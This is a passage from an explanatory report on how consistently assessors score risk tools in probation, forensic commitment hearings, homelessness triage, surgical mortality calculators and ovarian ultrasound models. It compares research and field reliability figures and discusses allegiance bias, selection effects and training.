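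Officers and supervisors agreed more than 90 per cent of the time on every item, with weighted kappas from 0.72 to 0.94. (A weighted kappa counts small disagreements as less serious than large ones.) They agreed on the total score in 74.5 per cent of cases and on the risk level in 83.3 per cent (weighted kappa 0.72). Even with a short tool and mostly factual items, about one defendant in six would have had a different risk level if a supervisor had done the scoring.

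The supervisors also gave slightly higher scores, with an average total of 2.78 compared with 2.54 for the officers. Their averages were higher on six of the seven items and equal on the other, and the gap was largest for employment and recent drug use. It isn't clear whether the officers were lenient or the supervisors strict, but percentages and kappas tend not to show small systematic differences like this one.

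The main weakness, as Kennealy points out, is that the supervisors relied on the officers' notes. If an officer misunderstood and misrecorded an answer about drug use, the supervisor would copy the mistake. Kennealy is somewhat reassured that the interview items had kappas about as high as the items from official records, but the kappas could also be this high if the notes contained the officers' conclusions and the supervisors repeated them. He recommends that agencies also use training cases, with a recorded interview and extracts from the file, so that all raters have the same information and can score the defendant's own answers instead of someone's notes.

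### Scorers who thought they knew who was paying

As far as anyone knows, the assessors described so far had no reason to prefer a high score to a low one, but expert witnesses do. In about twenty American states, a court can confine someone in a secure hospital after a prison sentence for a sexual offence if experts consider him likely to offend again. Prosecutors and defence lawyers each hire their own experts, who often score him with the same tools. Opposing experts' scores tend to favour the side that hired them, but lawyers may simply be choosing experts who already agree with them.

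*Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2013) used an elaborate deception to answer the question in its title. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the researchers offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training if they would return later to score case files for an out-of-state agency at $100 a file. The 118 people who accepted, from 15 states, spent two days learning the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised (PCL-R) and a version of the Static-99. The PCL-R requires the assessor to judge traits such as lack of remorse and gives a total of up to 40.

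Three weeks later, 108 of them came back, and the researchers had randomly assigned each to the prosecution or the defence. A retired lawyer met them for about 15 minutes and claimed to represent their assigned side. He made slightly slanted but realistic remarks and, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* describes, hinted at more paid work in future. Both sides scored the same three files, and some assessors scored a fourth, of a man with very few psychopathic traits. The files contained real police, court and prison records, along with an invented interview transcript. Only four assessors guessed that the job was a pretence.

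On all three main cases, the "prosecution" experts' PCL-R scores averaged about 3 points higher than the "defence" experts' scores. Murrie and colleagues then paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as might happen at a trial. In 29 per cent of pairs, the prosecution expert's score was more than 6 points higher. Ordinary scoring error would produce a gap that large in that direction in fewer than 3 per cent of pairs. For the Static-99, the equivalent gap of more than two standard errors appeared in 18 to 20 per cent of pairs.

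The largest difference between the two sides was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores are roughly normal, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would have about a 73 per cent chance of scoring the man higher than a randomly chosen defence expert would, compared with 50 per cent if the hiring side made no difference. A 3-point shift would move a man's PCL-R score from 28 to 31, past the 30 that Pacific Standard gives as the usual danger mark.

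This is the strongest of the experiments described here, because the experts were assigned to sides at random and the two groups were otherwise alike. Lawyers may well pick sympathetic experts, but that can't explain the effect here. The experts had trained in both tools three weeks earlier, for about as long as such experts usually train. The training did not remove the effect, and without an untrained group the experiment can't show whether it reduced it. There was no neutral group either, so the experiment can't show whether the prosecution's experts scored too high, the defence's too low, or both. The scores also don't show which side was closer to the men's real risk of reoffending.

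The effect was smaller on the Static-99, which leaves less to judgement, and this supports the use of checkable items. But the effect did not disappear. Even with firm coding rules, an assessor has to decide whether an ambiguous record meets a definition, and a quarter of an hour with a lawyer can apparently influence those decisions. The influence can also continue after scoring. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* describes a later survey of 109 evaluators, which found that the two sides differed in which reoffending rates they reported alongside a score.

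Probation officers may have an incentive to score high, as a prosecutor's expert does, if Oleson and colleagues are right to suggest that officers are blamed for underrating people but not for overrating them. In a trial, the bias becomes visible because the two experts have opposite incentives and their scores diverge, but officers in the same department share an incentive, so they could all score too high and still agree with one another.

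Asking assessors whether they favor the side that retained them wouldn't reveal the bias. The Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* reports that not every expert showed the bias, and most of those who did were presumably unaware of it. *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* (Murrie and Boccaccini, 2014) describes follow-up surveys in which experts knew that such bias existed but often had a "blind spot" about their own. Public-sector experts thought private practitioners were the vulnerable ones, and older and younger experts blamed each other. A course that only warns assessors about bias may therefore achieve little, because each can assume the warning is about someone else.

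## Reliability on real cases

Field reliability is how closely assessors agree on real cases, where the score feeds into a decision about the person. In a scoring exercise, every assessor gets the same information and nobody's release depends on the score. Measuring field reliability requires a second assessor to score every case in the sample, and few agencies have paid for one.

### How rarely anyone checks

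*Risk Assessment Instruments Validated and Implemented in Correctional Settings* (Desmarais and Singh, 2013) reviewed 53 American studies, covering 72 samples, of tools that predict general reoffending by adults. Two of the 53 reported inter-rater reliability. The studies came from a search for evaluations published between 1970 and 2012, which returned 173 records.

The search excluded tools for sexual or violent offences and tools for young people. De Beuf, de Ruiter and colleagues (2021) report in *Taking “the boss” into the real world* that most field studies of reliability concern the PCL-R and tools for violence and sexual violence. The gap in field studies is therefore probably widest for the general tools that agencies use on most of the people they supervise.

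Räz found in 2024 that COMPAS still had no published inter-rater study, more than a decade after that count. He suspects that agencies lack the resources, since scoring one person takes 10 to 60 minutes and a reliability study needs at least two people to do it. He also quotes Baird's complaint that much of the available evidence concerns internal consistency, which is how strongly a tool's items rise and fall together. Internal consistency is a poor substitute for agreement between officers, because a halo effect makes the items on a form more consistent with one another while reducing that agreement.

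### Agreement in the field

Much of the field evidence comes from American civil-commitment hearings, which decide whether to confine a man in hospital after his sentence. *Reliability of risk assessment measures used in sexually violent predator proceedings* (Miller, Kimonis and colleagues, 2012) measured agreement on the Static-99, the PCL-R and the Minnesota Sex Offender Screening Tool–Revised (MnSOST-R). *Rater (dis)agreement on risk assessment measures in sexually violent predator proceedings* (Meeks, Turner and colleagues, 2009) compared the scores that experts for opposing sides reported for the same man. *California Sexually Violent Predator (SVP) Evaluations in the Field* covers 395 people whom the state considered for commitment between 2012 and 2017.

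Other researchers have studied probation and youth care. Vincent and colleagues followed their classroom exercise with 80 real cases. In *Reevaluating inter-rater reliability in offender risk assessment* (2012), van der Knaap, Leenarts and colleagues had pairs of probation officers assess the same people with the RISc, the Dutch probation service's tool. De Beuf and colleagues studied a Dutch secure home for young people that used the START:AV, a tool for judging the short-term risk of eight outcomes, including violence, suicide and running away.

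| Study | Tool and cases | The two assessors | Agreement on the total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | Civil commitment | Mental health professionals | ICC: Static-99 0.78, MnSOST-R 0.74, PCL-R 0.60 |
| Meeks and colleagues | Civil commitment | Experts for opposing sides | ICC: Static-99 0.64, MnSOST-R 0.48, PCL-R 0.42 |
| *California Sexually Violent Predator (SVP) Evaluations in the Field* | Static-99R, 395 people | Experts in the state's own evaluations | ICC "good to excellent" |
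| Vincent and colleagues | SAVRY, 80 young offenders | Probation officer and trained research assistant | ICC "excellent" |
| van der Knaap and colleagues | RISc, 75 adults | Two probation officers, separate interviews | T = 0.68 |
| De Beuf and colleagues | START:AV, 100 forms | Clinician and researcher, same file | ICC: strengths 0.42, vulnerabilities 0.54 |

The verbal labels for reliability depend on the scale. The Bureau of Justice Assistance repeats a convention in which an ICC of 0.40 to 0.59 is adequate and one of 0.60 to 0.74 is good. De Beuf and colleagues use a stricter scale, on which anything below 0.50 is poor and only values above 0.90 are excellent. An ICC of 0.42 is therefore adequate on the first scale but poor on the second. On the more lenient scale, the PCL-R's 0.60 also counts as good, even though the PCL-R is used in proceedings that can lead to indefinite detention.

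### Experts in commitment cases

Miller and colleagues found lower agreement on all three tools than the tools' own manuals report. *Assessing the Dimensional Structure and Measurement Invariance of STABLE-2007 Scores* gives research ICCs of 0.84 to 0.95 for the Static-99R, which are also higher than Miller and colleagues' figures. Agreement was highest on the Static-99 and lowest on the PCL-R, as expected given that PCL-R items require more interpretation.

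An ICC of 0.60 allows large differences between evaluators. If PCL-R scores have a standard deviation of 8 points, two evaluators will typically differ by 5 to 6 points on the 40-point scale. At an ICC of 0.42, they will typically differ by about 7 points.

The figures for opposing experts are lower on every tool, by 0.14 for the Static-99, 0.18 for the PCL-R and 0.26 for the MnSOST-R. Meeks and colleagues found that the differences often favoured the side that had hired the expert, though the Static-99 seemed less affected. Murrie and Boccaccini, who worked on that study, later ran the experiment that randomly assigned experts to sides, which makes it more plausible that hiring caused some of the difference here. Hiring probably did not cause all of it, because only contested cases have opposing experts, and those cases are likely to be harder.

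Agreement on PCL-R scores can also be low when there are no opposing lawyers. Palo Alto University's *PCL-R Demonstrates Inadequate Field Reliability and Validity* summarises a 2017 study by Inge Jeandarme and colleagues, who found low agreement in ordinary prison and hospital practice. Using assessors who aren't hired by either side would probably help, but it would not raise agreement to the figures in the PCL-R manual.

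A much larger study suggests that agreement is worst at the threshold for the most serious risk label, where it matters most. *Does field reliability for Static-99 scores decrease as scores increase?* (Rice, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2014) compared the first and most recent Static-99 scores of 21,983 people convicted of sexual offences. The high-risk band on the original Static-99 starts at 6. Only about 40 per cent of people who first scored 6 had the same score later, compared with more than 60 per cent at some lower scores.

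Some of those changes are not errors, because a new conviction can properly raise a score. Some high first scores are also too high by chance and tend to fall when the person is scored again. A high score also means that more items count against the person, and a second assessor may disagree about any of them.

### Two interviews, a month apart

The Dutch probation study comes closest to testing what happens when a different officer assesses the same person. The researchers picked 38 certified officers at random and paired them. Each officer asked clients to take part, and those who agreed had a second interview with the other officer in the pair, who did not discuss the case with the first. Clients received €25 for the second assessment. Of the 90 who agreed, 75 had two usable assessments, an average of 31 days apart.

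The RISc has 61 items in twelve sections, which produce a total score and one of three risk levels. Agreement between two officers on the total was 0.68 on an index called T, which runs from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement. T is a relative of the prevalence-adjusted kappa, not an ICC, and normally treats every category as equally likely by chance. If the researchers calculated it that way on the three risk levels, the two officers gave about 79 per cent of people the same level.

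Agreement was lowest on attitudes (0.43), family relationships (0.48) and accommodation (0.50). It was highest on emotional wellbeing (0.78), which might be expected to require more interpretation than accommodation. On thinking and behaviour, only one of the eight items reached at least moderate agreement, yet the section as a whole reached 0.58, possibly because some of the officers' errors on single items cancelled out.

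The month between interviews explains a little of the disagreement. The officers' kappa on whether the person was in detention was 0.87. Two officers are unlikely to misjudge that, so some people had presumably entered or left custody between interviews. Van der Knaap and colleagues consider it very unlikely that the needs the tool measures would change much in a month without treatment, but a job offer or the end of a relationship could change them. The longest gap between interviews was 136 days.

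Van der Knaap and colleagues compared their results with an exercise on OASys, the British tool on which the RISc is modelled, in which 178 practitioners scored filmed interviews with actors. The Dutch officers, who asked their own questions, agreed about as well on the total score and somewhat better on the section scores. The paper's inference that different interviewing styles do not lead officers to different conclusions goes too far, because the two studies used different cases and the OASys exercise had only three. The Dutch officers also chose which clients to ask and knew that a colleague would check their work. De Beuf and colleagues count only assessments made for a real decision as field data, so the second interviews, which were done only for the research, would not qualify.

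### One file, two readers

De Beuf and colleagues avoided this problem for one set of scores by using forms that staff had completed for treatment planning. Twelve treatment coordinators had scored the forms, and four researchers rescored 100 of them from the files the coordinators had at the time. The coordinators had also met the young people and could watch them on the unit.

Two earlier research studies of the START:AV found ICCs of 0.82 to 0.92 for the total scores, much higher than the field figures of 0.42 and 0.54. The earlier studies measured absolute agreement, but De Beuf and colleagues measured consistency, which ignores differences in strictness between raters. They chose it because staff don't apply cut-offs to the totals. The researchers were stricter than the staff, scoring strengths 4.4 points lower and vulnerabilities 4.7 points higher, out of 52. Including that difference,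 as the earlier studies did, would lower the field ICCs to roughly 0.36 and 0.43.

The coordinators may have been too generous to young people they were responsible for treating. Or the files may record fights and absences more faithfully than they record kindness, so anyone scoring from them sees fewer strengths. Comparing the two sets of scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

Some disagreements were about facts, such as whether there had been violence in the previous few months. The researchers and coordinators answered this yes-or-no question from the same file, but in 21 cases only the researchers recorded violence, and in 4 only the coordinator did.

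The coordinators' final judgements were generally more reliable than the totals. After rating the items, an assessor using the START:AV decides whether the risk of each outcome is low, moderate or high, without adding up the item scores. For violence, the ICC was 0.64, compared with 0.60 and 0.51 in the two research studies, and for suicide it was 0.84, compared with 0.52 in the one study that measured it. For unauthorised absences it was only 0.39, compared with 0.89. The research figures are rough, since one study had 12 assessments and the other 30. Even so, staff in this home apparently agreed with researchers more about who was in danger than about the reasons.

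### Ranking people for housing

This problem also arises outside criminal justice. American communities have far fewer subsidised homes than homeless people, and the federal housing department requires communities to prioritise the most vulnerable through a standard process. Many adopted the Vulnerability Index–Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT), a short questionnaire about housing history, health and safety. *Looking Back at the VI-SPDAT Before Moving Forward* (Moses and Oliva, 2022) reports that the tool was released in 2013 and was in use in at least 39 states by 2015. A high score points to permanent housing with support, a middle score to a short-term subsidy, and a low score to the ordinary housing market.

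Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability and Validity of the Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT)*, studied the records of 1,495 people who had answered the questionnaire in one Midwestern county between 2014 and 2016. According to Homeless Hub's summary of the study, *New Research on the Reliability and Validity of the VI-SPDAT* (2018), 89 per cent of those who answered it twice got a different score the second time. Four items on which interviewers rated the person's impairment by observation were also inconsistent, and the developers dropped them from the second version.

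The 89 per cent figure may sound worse than it is, because it counts a change of one point as heavily as a change of ten, though in some places one point decides who qualifies for a home. The figure also combines changes with different causes. The person's life may have changed, a different interviewer may have asked the questions, or the person may have answered the same question differently after coming to trust the staff or learning that illness counts towards housing.

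A later study in Utah separated some of these causes, using statewide records from 2014 to 2022 on the VI-SPDAT, the longer SPDAT and the family versions of both. NLIHC's *Research Identifies Limitations to Reliability of Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tools (SPDATs)* (2025) reports that two scorings by the same provider agreed better than two by different providers on all four tools. A change of assessor therefore adds disagreement beyond any caused by changes in the person. The researchers attribute this to familiarity, which may lead people to answer more openly. A provider might also remember or look up the earlier score, which would increase agreement without making the scores more accurate.

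Agreement between a person's scores fell as the time between assessments grew, regardless of who did the scoring, and fell most steeply between six months and a year. Many communities reassess people once a year, so the score used to set someone's place in the queue may be well out of date.

Rehn (2026), in *Chronically Inaccurate?*, also found that the Utah tools gave lower vulnerability scores to people of colour, men, older adults and veterans than to others, although these groups often faced greater risk. A reliability study would not detect a shared error of this kind.

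In December 2020 OrgCode, one of the VI-SPDAT's makers, announced that it would phase the tool out. Moses and Oliva report its concerns that communities were letting the score alone decide who got housing, and that some had downloaded the free form and used it without proper training. No single tool replaced it. USC's *Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement* (2023) describes a Los Angeles project that revised the questions, the way staff ask them and the scoring, and then ran a pilot. Multnomah County's *Multnomah Services and Screening Tool* (2024) is a local form from Portland, Oregon, with a script for assessors to read aloud before they ask for consent to share the answers. Napa County, California, kept the VI-SPDAT, and Homebase's *Napa VI-SPDAT Single Adult Facilitation Guide* (2025) gives interviewers there a sample introduction and advice on accuracy. Each community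 with its own form now needs its own reliability study, and small communities are the least likely to be able to afford one.

### Why field figures fall short

Research studies remove many causes of disagreement before scoring begins. In *Interrater and intra-rater reliability of the VERA-2R tool*, Duits and Kempes (2023) tested a Dutch-developed revision of a tool for assessing violent extremists. Two researchers took the same two-day course and scored 30 convicted people from the same extensive court files. When sources in a file might conflict, the second researcher was told which one the first had relied on. When the file had no information on an item, both entered 0. The average ICC was 0.79 for items about beliefs and 0.82 for items about social context and intentions. Duits and Kempes call this a research setting. Two professionals who each had to find the documents, decide which to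 believe and interview the person would probably agree less.

Raters in research and in the field also differ. Palo Alto University's *But does it actually work* notes that research projects retrain or replace unreliable raters, so a published research ICC describes the raters who remained. A probation department rarely removes an officer for scoring inconsistently, and it doesn't know which officers do so unless someone rescores cases.

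Attention probably matters too. De Beuf and colleagues note that people perform differently when they know someone is monitoring their errors, and research raters always know this. A heavy workload could reduce attention, though none of these studies measured it. A RISc assessment takes four to five hours, including the file, the interview and a discussion with a senior officer, so a busy officer has good reason to skim the file.

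Unlike research assistants, staff also have a stake in the score. An expert works for a client, a hospital may want to discharge or transfer a patient, and clinicians can come to like or dislike a patient. Interviewees have a stake too. Research projects usually promise confidentiality and do not penalize refusal, so an interviewee may speak more freely to a researcher than to an officer who will write to the judge.

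### When everyone is high risk

The ICC can fall even when assessors score as well as before. It depends on how large scoring error is relative to the differences between cases, so it falls when the cases are more alike.

Suppose that assessors' errors on a tool have a standard deviation of 2 points, which is a variance of 4, and that no assessor is stricter than another. They first score a mixed probation caseload, whose true scores have a standard deviation of 4. They then score men whom the state has already selected as dangerous, whose true scores have a standard deviation of only 2:

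| | Mixed caseload | Selected men |
|---|---|---|
| Variance between cases | 16 | 4 |
| Error variance | 4 | 4 |
| ICC | 16 / 20 = 0.80 | 4 / 8 = 0.50 |
| Average gap between two assessors | 2.3 points | 2.3 points |

Anyone who saw only the ICCs would think that the assessors had become careless. The remedy is to report the size of the error in points alongside the ICC, which takes one more line of arithmetic:

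standard deviation of the error = standard deviation of the recorded scores × √(1 − ICC)

The recorded scores have a standard deviation of 4.47 in the mixed caseload and 2.83 among the selected men, and the formula gives 2 for both.

This effect probably accounts for part of the drop in commitment cases, because the state screens out most low-risk men before an expert sees them. It may also affect the START:AV figures, since a judge must order each admission to Dutch secure care and nearly everybody there has serious problems. It cannot explain the average differences between researchers and coordinators of 7.5 points on strengths and 6.6 on vulnerabilities, because those gaps don't depend on how much the young people vary. Results from Rice and colleagues suggest that errors also grow as scores rise, which would lower the ICC further in commitment cases.

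The 0.50 is still accurate for a court that sees only the selected men. Such a court has to tell these men apart, and half the variation in their scores is error.

Selection can also make a tool look less reliable than it is. In Utah, people generally took the full SPDAT only if they had scored high on the short version, which should have narrowed the range of scores and lowered the ICC. The full tool still had better rater reliability. The researchers suspect this is because its users must take more thorough training, although errors also have more chance to cancel out on a longer form.

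### Field programmes that score well

The California study is the best evidence that field scoring can be reliable. Two experts scored the Static-99R within one point of each other 87 per cent of the time, on a scale from −3 to 12. The ICC was good to excellent among people who met the criteria for commitment, people who did not, and people on whom the evaluators disagreed. Even experts who reached opposite conclusions about a man had usually given him similar scores, so they must have disagreed mainly about something else, such as a diagnosis or how to weigh the evidence.

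These experts were evaluating people for the state before a trial, so they had no opposing clients to please. This is probably the main difference from the cases Meeks and colleagues studied. California also requires regular training for people who score the tool. The scores may not have been fully independent, however. The state routinely scores men convicted of sexual offences, so an evaluator may have found an earlier score in the file and been reluctant to depart from it.

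The SAVRY study is encouraging because that tool relies on judgement and the assessors were ordinary juvenile probation officers in Louisiana. Their agreement with the research assistants was excellent for the total score and most sections, and good for the overall risk rating. Vincent and colleagues consider these results comparable to those from more controlled research, but they call replication essential. The officers had recently been trained and may have known that researchers would check their forms, so agreement may be lower in routine practice.

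Results for general tools are mixed. The Bureau of Justice Assistance lists Grant Duwe's 2014 study in Minnesota, where ICCs ran from 0.81 to 0.94, among those with good reliability. It lists *In the eye of the beholder?* (Rocque and Plummer-Beale, 2014) among those with relatively low reliability. That study examined the LSI-R and its counterpart for young people in a working correctional agency. Newly trained staff had mostly agreed when they used the LSI-R to score a written vignette.

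De Beuf and colleagues conclude that reliability is not a fixed property of a tool, and that an agency cannot rely on another agency's figure. Measuring its own need not take much staff time. In the Dutch probation study, the second assessments, 75 in all, took four to five hours each. That is about 340 hours, or roughly two months of one officer's time.

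## Clinical calculators: one patient, several predictions

Most field studies of prison and probation tools measure only how much assessors disagree on the score. Medical researchers more often measure how much that disagreement changes the predicted probability, which a doctor might quote to a patient. They have done this for the risk of dying after an operation and the risk that a growth on or near an ovary is cancer.

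### Five anaesthetists and 34 patients

*An interrater reliability analysis of preoperative mortality risk calculators* (Vernooij, Roovers and colleagues, 2024) used the records of 34 adults at a teaching hospital in Arnhem, the Netherlands. All were candidates for elective surgery in 2015, but staff doubted that an operation would do them more good than harm and referred them to a meeting of specialists. Twenty had chronic heart failure.

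Five consultant anaesthetists, with 1 to 30 years' experience, independently entered every patient into three free online calculators, producing 170 calculations per calculator. POSPOM (the Preoperative Score to Predict Postoperative Mortality) estimates the chance of dying in hospital. SORT (the Surgical Outcome Risk Tool) and the American College of Surgeons' Surgical Risk Calculator (SRC) estimate the chance of dying within 30 days. All five anaesthetists worked from the same forms and specialists' reports. They were shown the websites but had no formal training, and none regularly used such calculators. The researchers deliberately let them decide what to enter when information was missing, because doctors have to do that in practice.

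| | SORT | POSPOM | SRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICC of the predicted risk (95% confidence interval) | 0.46 (0.30–0.63) | 0.63 (0.49–0.77) | 0.65 (0.51–0.78) |
| Lowest and highest risk calculated | 0.4%, 17% | 0.2%, 72% | 0%, 36% |
| Item with the least agreement (kappa) | Urgency of surgery (0.17) | Chronic respiratory failure (0.17) | Dyspnoea, or breathlessness (0.26) |
| Patients in the highest risk class, above 10% | 1 | 9 | 4 |
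| Average risk in that class | 15.6% | 34.1% | 22.7% |
| Typical spread between anaesthetists in that class | 8 points | 19 points | 12 points |

The last row is the square root of the average variance in that class. For a patient whose POSPOM risk averages 34 per cent, the range within one standard deviation of the mean is 15 to 53 per cent. Two anaesthetists with the same file could easily give this patient very different risk estimates. The SRC's figure of 12 points may come largely from one patient, since the class had only four patients and their average relative spread was only 28 per cent.

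The spread in percentage points was far smaller for low-risk patients, as one would expect from calculators in which an item multiplies the odds of death. If one disputed item doubles the odds, a risk of 1 per cent becomes 2 per cent, but a risk of 30 per cent becomes 46 per cent. According to the paper's abstract, the relative spread also increased with risk for POSPOM and SORT. The detailed figures don't support this for POSPOM, where the spread was 85 per cent of the average risk in the lowest risk class and 63 per cent in the highest.

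All five anaesthetists contributed to the variation, so retraining one outlier would not have solved the problem.

The choice of calculator also affected how many patients counted as high risk, which Vernooij and colleagues define using a 5 per cent risk of death. Of the 34 patients, 17 were high risk by POSPOM, 14 by the SRC and 8 by SORT. Better scoring would not remove this difference, because the calculators use different inputs and formulas.

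The study can't show which predictions were right. Sixteen patients had their operation and none of them died within 30 days, while one of the other 18 did. The average predictions imply between one and four deaths if all 34 had had surgery, which would still be too few to test the calculators. The study also covers only one hospital, and the anaesthetists never met the patients. The researchers excluded eight files because data were missing or the patient was under 18, so disagreement may be greater in practice, where files have gaps.

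### Typing errors and judgement errors

Some disagreements did not involve medical judgment. The kappa for the patient's sex was 0.83, the highest of any item in the SRC, but anaesthetists should never disagree about a patient's recorded sex. With 16 men and 18 women, that kappa corresponds to about seven wrong entries out of 170, assuming no patient's sex was entered wrongly more than once.

Age in SORT had a kappa of only 0.79, partly because the study required the anaesthetists to recalculate each patient's age and choose an age band. A calculator that took the date of birth from the hospital record would avoid both steps.

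Two anaesthetists can enter different values for breathlessness without either making a typing error. One may count a patient who gets out of breath on the stairs, while the other counts only someone who is breathless at rest. Chronic respiratory failure and heart failure also require interpretation, and Vernooij and colleagues identify such heart and lung items as sources of the variation.

The low kappa for urgency is harder to interpret because every patient was a candidate for elective surgery. Most of the answers were probably the same, so the prevalence problem may explain much of the low figure.

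Training can teach staff when a calculator counts a patient as breathless, but it won't do much to prevent slips on a drop-down menu. Vernooij and colleagues therefore recommend mandatory training and building the calculators into electronic records, so that doctors no longer type in facts the hospital already holds. They also recommend calculators with fewer items that need interpretation.

They don't say how much of the spread each kind of error caused, but they kept the completed forms, so they could find out. Correcting only age and sex on the forms, recalculating the risks and comparing the ICCs would show how much a hospital could gain from software alone.

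### Two examiners and the same ovary

The International Ovarian Tumor Analysis (IOTA) group publishes standard terms for describing growths on or beside the ovary, and formulas that estimate the risk of cancer from those descriptions. The examiner records, for example, whether a cyst's inner wall is irregular and whether the mass casts an acoustic shadow, a dark area on the scan caused by something blocking the sound. The examiner also rates blood flow with a colour score from 1 to 4.

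Sladkevicius and Valentin (2015), in *Inter-observer agreement in describing the ultrasound appearance of adnexal masses*, had two experienced examiners independently scan the same 117 women. They put each examiner's description into two of the group's formulas, LR1 and LR2, and treated a risk of 10 per cent or more as a sign of cancer. The two descriptions led to the same classification for 98 women with LR1 and 99 with LR2 (kappa 0.68 for both), so about one woman in six would have been classified differently depending on who examined her.

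The predicted risks were more than 25 percentage points apart for 11 women (9 per cent) with LR1 and for 14 women (12 per cent) with LR2. Most of the largest gaps came from four features: wall irregularity, acoustic shadows, the colour score, and blood flow in papillary projections, which are solid growths protruding from the cyst wall. Sladkevicius and Valentin conclude that agreement on the classification was good but that doctors should be cautious about telling an individual woman her predicted risk.

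Their earlier work supports this caution. In Sladkevicius and Valentin (2012), *Intra- and inter-observer agreement when describing adnexal masses*, agreement on calculated risks above 10 per cent was too poor for the figures to distinguish between individuals at different risk, but the examiners' own opinion of whether a mass was malignant was highly reproducible. The study did not use live scans, which may have affected the results.

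Newer formulas still have this problem. In *Subjective Assessment of Adnexal Masses Using Various Ultrasonographic Diagnostic Models* (2025), two radiologists independently described the masses of 198 Australian women. The study includes LR2 and two later IOTA models: the Simple Rules Risk Model and ADNEX, which also estimates the type of tumour.

| Model | Risks more than 30 points apart | Risks more than 50 points apart |
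|---|---|---|
| Simple Rules Risk Model | at least 19% of women | 5% |
| LR2 | at least 18% | 10% |
| ADNEX | at least 12% | 5% |

The gaps look larger than in the 2015 study, but these women came from cancer meetings at two specialist centres, and 35 per cent had malignant or borderline tumours, compared with 20 per cent in the earlier study. ADNEX had the fewest large gaps in this sample, but the difference between 24 women and 36 or 38 is not strong evidence that it is more reliable.

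### What courses and certificates did

The IOTA formulas are meant to let less experienced examiners do as well as experts. Van Holsbeke, Daemen and colleagues tested this in *Ultrasound methods to distinguish between malignant and benign adnexal masses* (2009) with two trainees who had each done over 700 scans. The trainees took a theoretical course on the terms and formulas, and then they and an expert described stored images of the same 165 masses. The researchers had deliberately left out the easy cases, and 42 per cent of the masses were malignant.

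The AUC of the main IOTA formula was 0.83 for one trainee and 0.84 for the other, compared with 0.93 for the expert. The trainees mostly missed signs of cancer rather than making random errors, so the formula detected 70 and 54 per cent of malignant masses with their scores and 83 per cent with the expert's. For random noise alone to cause a loss of AUC this large, about three-fifths of the variation within each group would have to be error, according to the formula in the section on measurement theory, even if the expert's scores contained none.

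The researchers went back over malignant masses that the formula had caught with the expert's description but missed with a trainee's. A single mass could involve several mistakes:

| Mistake | Trainee 1 (10 masses) | Trainee 2 (18 masses) |
|---|---|---|
| Missed an irregular cyst wall | 9 | 17 |
| Missed a solid component | 7 | 16 |
| Misread acoustic shadows | 3 | 10 |
| Left out the woman's history of ovarian cancer | 3 | 4 |
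| Missed blood flow in a papillary projection | 1 | 3 |

The fourth row is an entry error. The trainees had been given the woman's history but forgot to enter it. A form that required an answer before calculating would probably have caught all seven cases, but it would not have helped trainees who failed to see an irregular wall.

The trainees also judged the masses without a formula before and after the course. The AUC of these judgements hardly changed for one trainee (0.84 to 0.86) and fell for the other (0.85 to 0.80, a difference that could be chance). Both became less likely to call a mass malignant. The first trainee's detection rate fell from 84 to 70 per cent, while the share of benign masses correctly identified rose from 77 to 92 per cent. The course apparently made the trainees more reluctant to diagnose cancer without making them better at recognising it.

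The trainees didn't use the formula before the course, so this doesn't show that the course failed to improve the formula's inputs. Van Holsbeke and colleagues suspect that the course spent too little time on the features in the formula and recommend adding hands-on practice. The trainees' task may also have been easier because they mostly used the original examiner's measurements.

Certification looks more effective in Massobrio, Mariani and colleagues (2023), *Ultrasonographic diagnosis of adnexal masses*. Eleven observers watched videos of 70 masses and judged whether each was benign or malignant, without using a risk formula. Four were residents, the least experienced group, and two of them had passed the IOTA certification test. The certified residents had AUCs of 0.89 and 0.87, and the uncertified ones 0.69 and 0.70. The residents were not randomly assigned to certification, so the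 two who chose to take the test may already have been keener or better taught.

The residents are another example of raters agreeing on the wrong answer. The uncertified pair agreed more on whether a mass was malignant (kappa 0.56) than the certified pair did (0.41), but each uncertified resident called more than half of the benign masses malignant.

The largest study of the models with examiners of varied experience, *External validation of ultrasound-based models* (Moro, Momi and colleagues, 2025), is more encouraging. It followed 1,431 women at 21 Italian centres whose examiners had all taken the IOTA course and passed its test. The IOTA models had AUCs of 0.90 to 0.95 in every subgroup, including women whose examiners had done fewer than 500 scans. This suggests that certified beginners can provide good inputs.

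It is weaker evidence about certification itself, because there were no uncertified examiners to compare with. Examiners with fewer than 500 scans saw only 123 of the women, 21 of whom had malignant tumours, so the AUC for that group is uncertain by roughly 0.08 either way. Moro and colleagues also note that the groups may have seen different types of tumour. The results may differ from those of the two trainees in the 2009 study partly because difficult cases were chosen for that study.

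Researchers also differ over how tightly to control who examines patients when they test such models. The British protocol *Refining Ovarian Cancer Test accuracy Scores (ROCkeTS)* (2016) required face-to-face training and a competence assessment, and allowed only staff on a register to scan women for the study. The Danish study *Evaluation of the IOTA ADNEX Model, Two‐Step Strategy and RMI* (2026) used certified and uncertified clinicians in routine care. Its researchers gave guidance at each site and put teaching material in every ultrasound room, but nobody checked the scans or descriptions. The British approach tests how well a model performs with good inputs, while the Danish one is closer to how it will perform for most patients. A hospital that relies on a study like the British one should check that its own examiners are as well trained.

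The definitions are also changing. According to *Terms, definitions and measurements to describe the sonographic features of adnexal tumors* (2026), questions at courses and congresses showed that some IOTA terms needed updating. The Static-99 manual grew for the same reason. If a revised term changes how examiners score an input, the existing formulas may need recalibrating. Researchers could check this by having examiners describe the same stored scans under both sets of definitions.

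### Reviewers whose job is scoring

Anaesthetists fill in calculators between other duties. The American College of Surgeons' National Surgical Quality Improvement Program, which compares hospitals' surgical results, instead uses dedicated reviewers, who follow a manual to record risk factors, operations and complications from patients' charts. PSQH's *The Critical Importance of Good Data to Improving Quality*, an older trade magazine article, describes the reviewers' training as a two-day course, a test and six online modules, each with a minimum score. The training is now online, and reviewers must retake a certification exam every year, according to the American College of Surgeons' *User Guide for the 2024 ACS NSQIP Participant Use Data File (PUF)* (2025).

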